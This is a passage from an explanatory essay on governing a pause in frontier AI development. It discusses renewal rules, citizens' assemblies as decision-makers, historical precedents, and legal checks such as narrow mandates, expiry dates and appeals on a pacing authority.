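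A pause on AI would also create groups with an interest in continuing it. Inspectors would want to keep their jobs. Companies with approved models would face no new competitors, so those that had resisted the pause might lobby to extend it.

Opponents of a pause tend to overlook the risk that political deadlock could let it lapse while AI was still unsafe. Legislators could reduce both this risk and the risk of a pause lasting too long by making short renewals easy and long ones difficult. For example, a simple majority could extend a pause by six months, while an extension of several years would need a two-thirds majority and a published review of what safety researchers had achieved.

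### Who has the right to decide?

Even a well-run authority would make decisions for billions of people who had no say in creating it. In Eunews, the European campaign group Eumans objects to developing such an important technology on terms set almost entirely by "a handful of companies and two governments". *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five American polls from 2026 in which 55% to 77% of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, but people who hold these views may not trust whoever would be in charge of slowing it.

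In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a different decision-maker, a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both the laboratories and national governments. They compare the AI race to a "stag hunt", or assurance game, in which hunters can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

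Each hunter has to trust all the others, which is harder in a large group. In the assurance game described earlier, a laboratory will slow down if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Suppose there are five laboratories and one defector would spoil the arrangement. If each of the other four is 90% likely to keep its word, independently of the rest, the chance that all four will is about 66%, slightly below the two-thirds needed for the fifth to slow down.

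Landemore and Tang argue that the players need verification and a witness they all believe. Evaluators hired by a laboratory, using risk thresholds the laboratory chose, will not reassure its rivals, let alone a rival government. An assembly of people with no stake in the race might be more believable. But a trusted witness helps only if the players would rather slow down together than win, and President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" suggests that he would not.

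### How a citizens' assembly might work

Organisers of citizens' assemblies usually choose members by lottery, then adjust the group to resemble the population in traits such as age, sex and education. Tang recalls how Taiwan did this in 2024, when fraudsters were using AI-generated videos in online advertisements. The government texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what to do, then chose 447 people who statistically matched the population. They deliberated in groups of ten, and a member had to persuade the other nine before an idea could go further.

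Choosing members from the whole world is harder because no list of everyone exists. For a global assembly on climate change in 2021, organisers picked 100 places at random, giving populous areas a higher chance, and asked local groups to find several candidates near each one. They then selected 100 members in a second lottery. If those seats were allocated by population, India would have about 18, China 17 and the United States four. Americans might object to having so few seats when most of the leading laboratories are in their country. Members from authoritarian countries might be afraid to disagree with their governments.

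*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly can develop standards of safety and responsibility in advance, but is poorly suited to working out what went wrong in a technical incident. That takes specialised knowledge and may involve information that is dangerous to share. An assembly would also be too slow to manage an emergency. A sensible arrangement could therefore be for the assembly to decide how much risk is acceptable and what should end a pause, and for experts to judge whether a particular model meets the assembly's conditions.

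An assembly alone would not be an authority, because it could not make anyone obey. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published a month before the article with Tang, sets out a plan in three stages. Companies would first consult the public through their chatbots, then people would deliberate online, and then local and national assemblies would feed into a global one, ideally convened by the United Nations. The resulting principles would have no legal force. Landemore hopes that they would gain influence over decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights has, and that countries that refused to take part would lose access to joint safety research and some chip supplies.

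Decades may be too long, and the quick first stage would again give the companies influence. Landemore acknowledges this problem and cites The Economist's comparison of 25 AI models with surveys of people in 88 countries. The models often expressed more extreme values than the average person, so a model asked to summarise public opinion might distort it.

A national assembly could have more power over a narrower question. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes an assembly of 100 randomly chosen Americans, who would serve two-year terms after three months of training. They would select three "constitutions", documents that set out how a model should behave, and a company would have to adopt one of them to win certain federal contracts. Companies could refuse, but few would want to lose the business. The assembly would influence how models behave, not how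 quickly companies develop them, though Congress could let a similar body choose the conditions for ending a pause.

The citizens' panel that reviewed genetic research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976 is an encouraging precedent. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) recounts that its members, who included a nurse, a nun and an engineer, heard months of evidence and then recommended safeguards much like the ones scientists had drawn up at Asilomar. The research went ahead. Observer credits the clear rules with attracting biotechnology companies to the city, although having Harvard and MIT nearby must also have helped. The panel was effective because it advised a city council with power over the city's laboratories, whereas no comparable government could enforce a global assembly's decisions.

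The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* questions the emphasis on such assemblies and argues that researchers should pay more attention to the lasting publics on which democracy depends. An assembly on AI would disband after reporting, and governments could ignore its conclusions unless parties, unions or campaigners kept pressing for action.

### Checks on the authority

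Governments could write four checks into the law that creates an authority. One is a narrow mandate. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as control over when developers build AIs above a specified capability level. A mandate based on that definition would exclude most software and most research. But officials can measure compute more easily than capability, so a practical mandate might cover only training runs above a compute threshold.

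| Check | How it could work | Harm it would reduce | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow mandate | The authority may inspect only large clusters and needs a new law to go further | Surveillance, lost benefits | Cheaper training makes the mandate too small |
| Expiry date | Its powers end after a few years unless legislators renew them | Permanence | Renewal can become routine, or fail because of a deadlock |
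| Appeal | A company can ask an independent court to overturn an order within 30 days | Abuse of power, lost benefits | Judges may have to rely on the authority's own experts |
| Published decisions | The authority gives its reasons and reports who lobbied it | Capture, abuse of power | It must keep some evidence secret |

An order to stop training would have to stay in force during an appeal. Otherwise, a four-month run might finish before the judges reached a decision. A short deadline for that decision would limit the harm to a company that won its appeal.

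These checks do little to prevent displacement, because they restrain the authority and not the people outside its reach. A narrow mandate leaves more places for research to move to, and evaders can use a published limit to work out how large a project can be without attracting inspectors. Bringing in more countries or tightening control of the chip supply would help, but either would give the authority more of the power that its critics fear.
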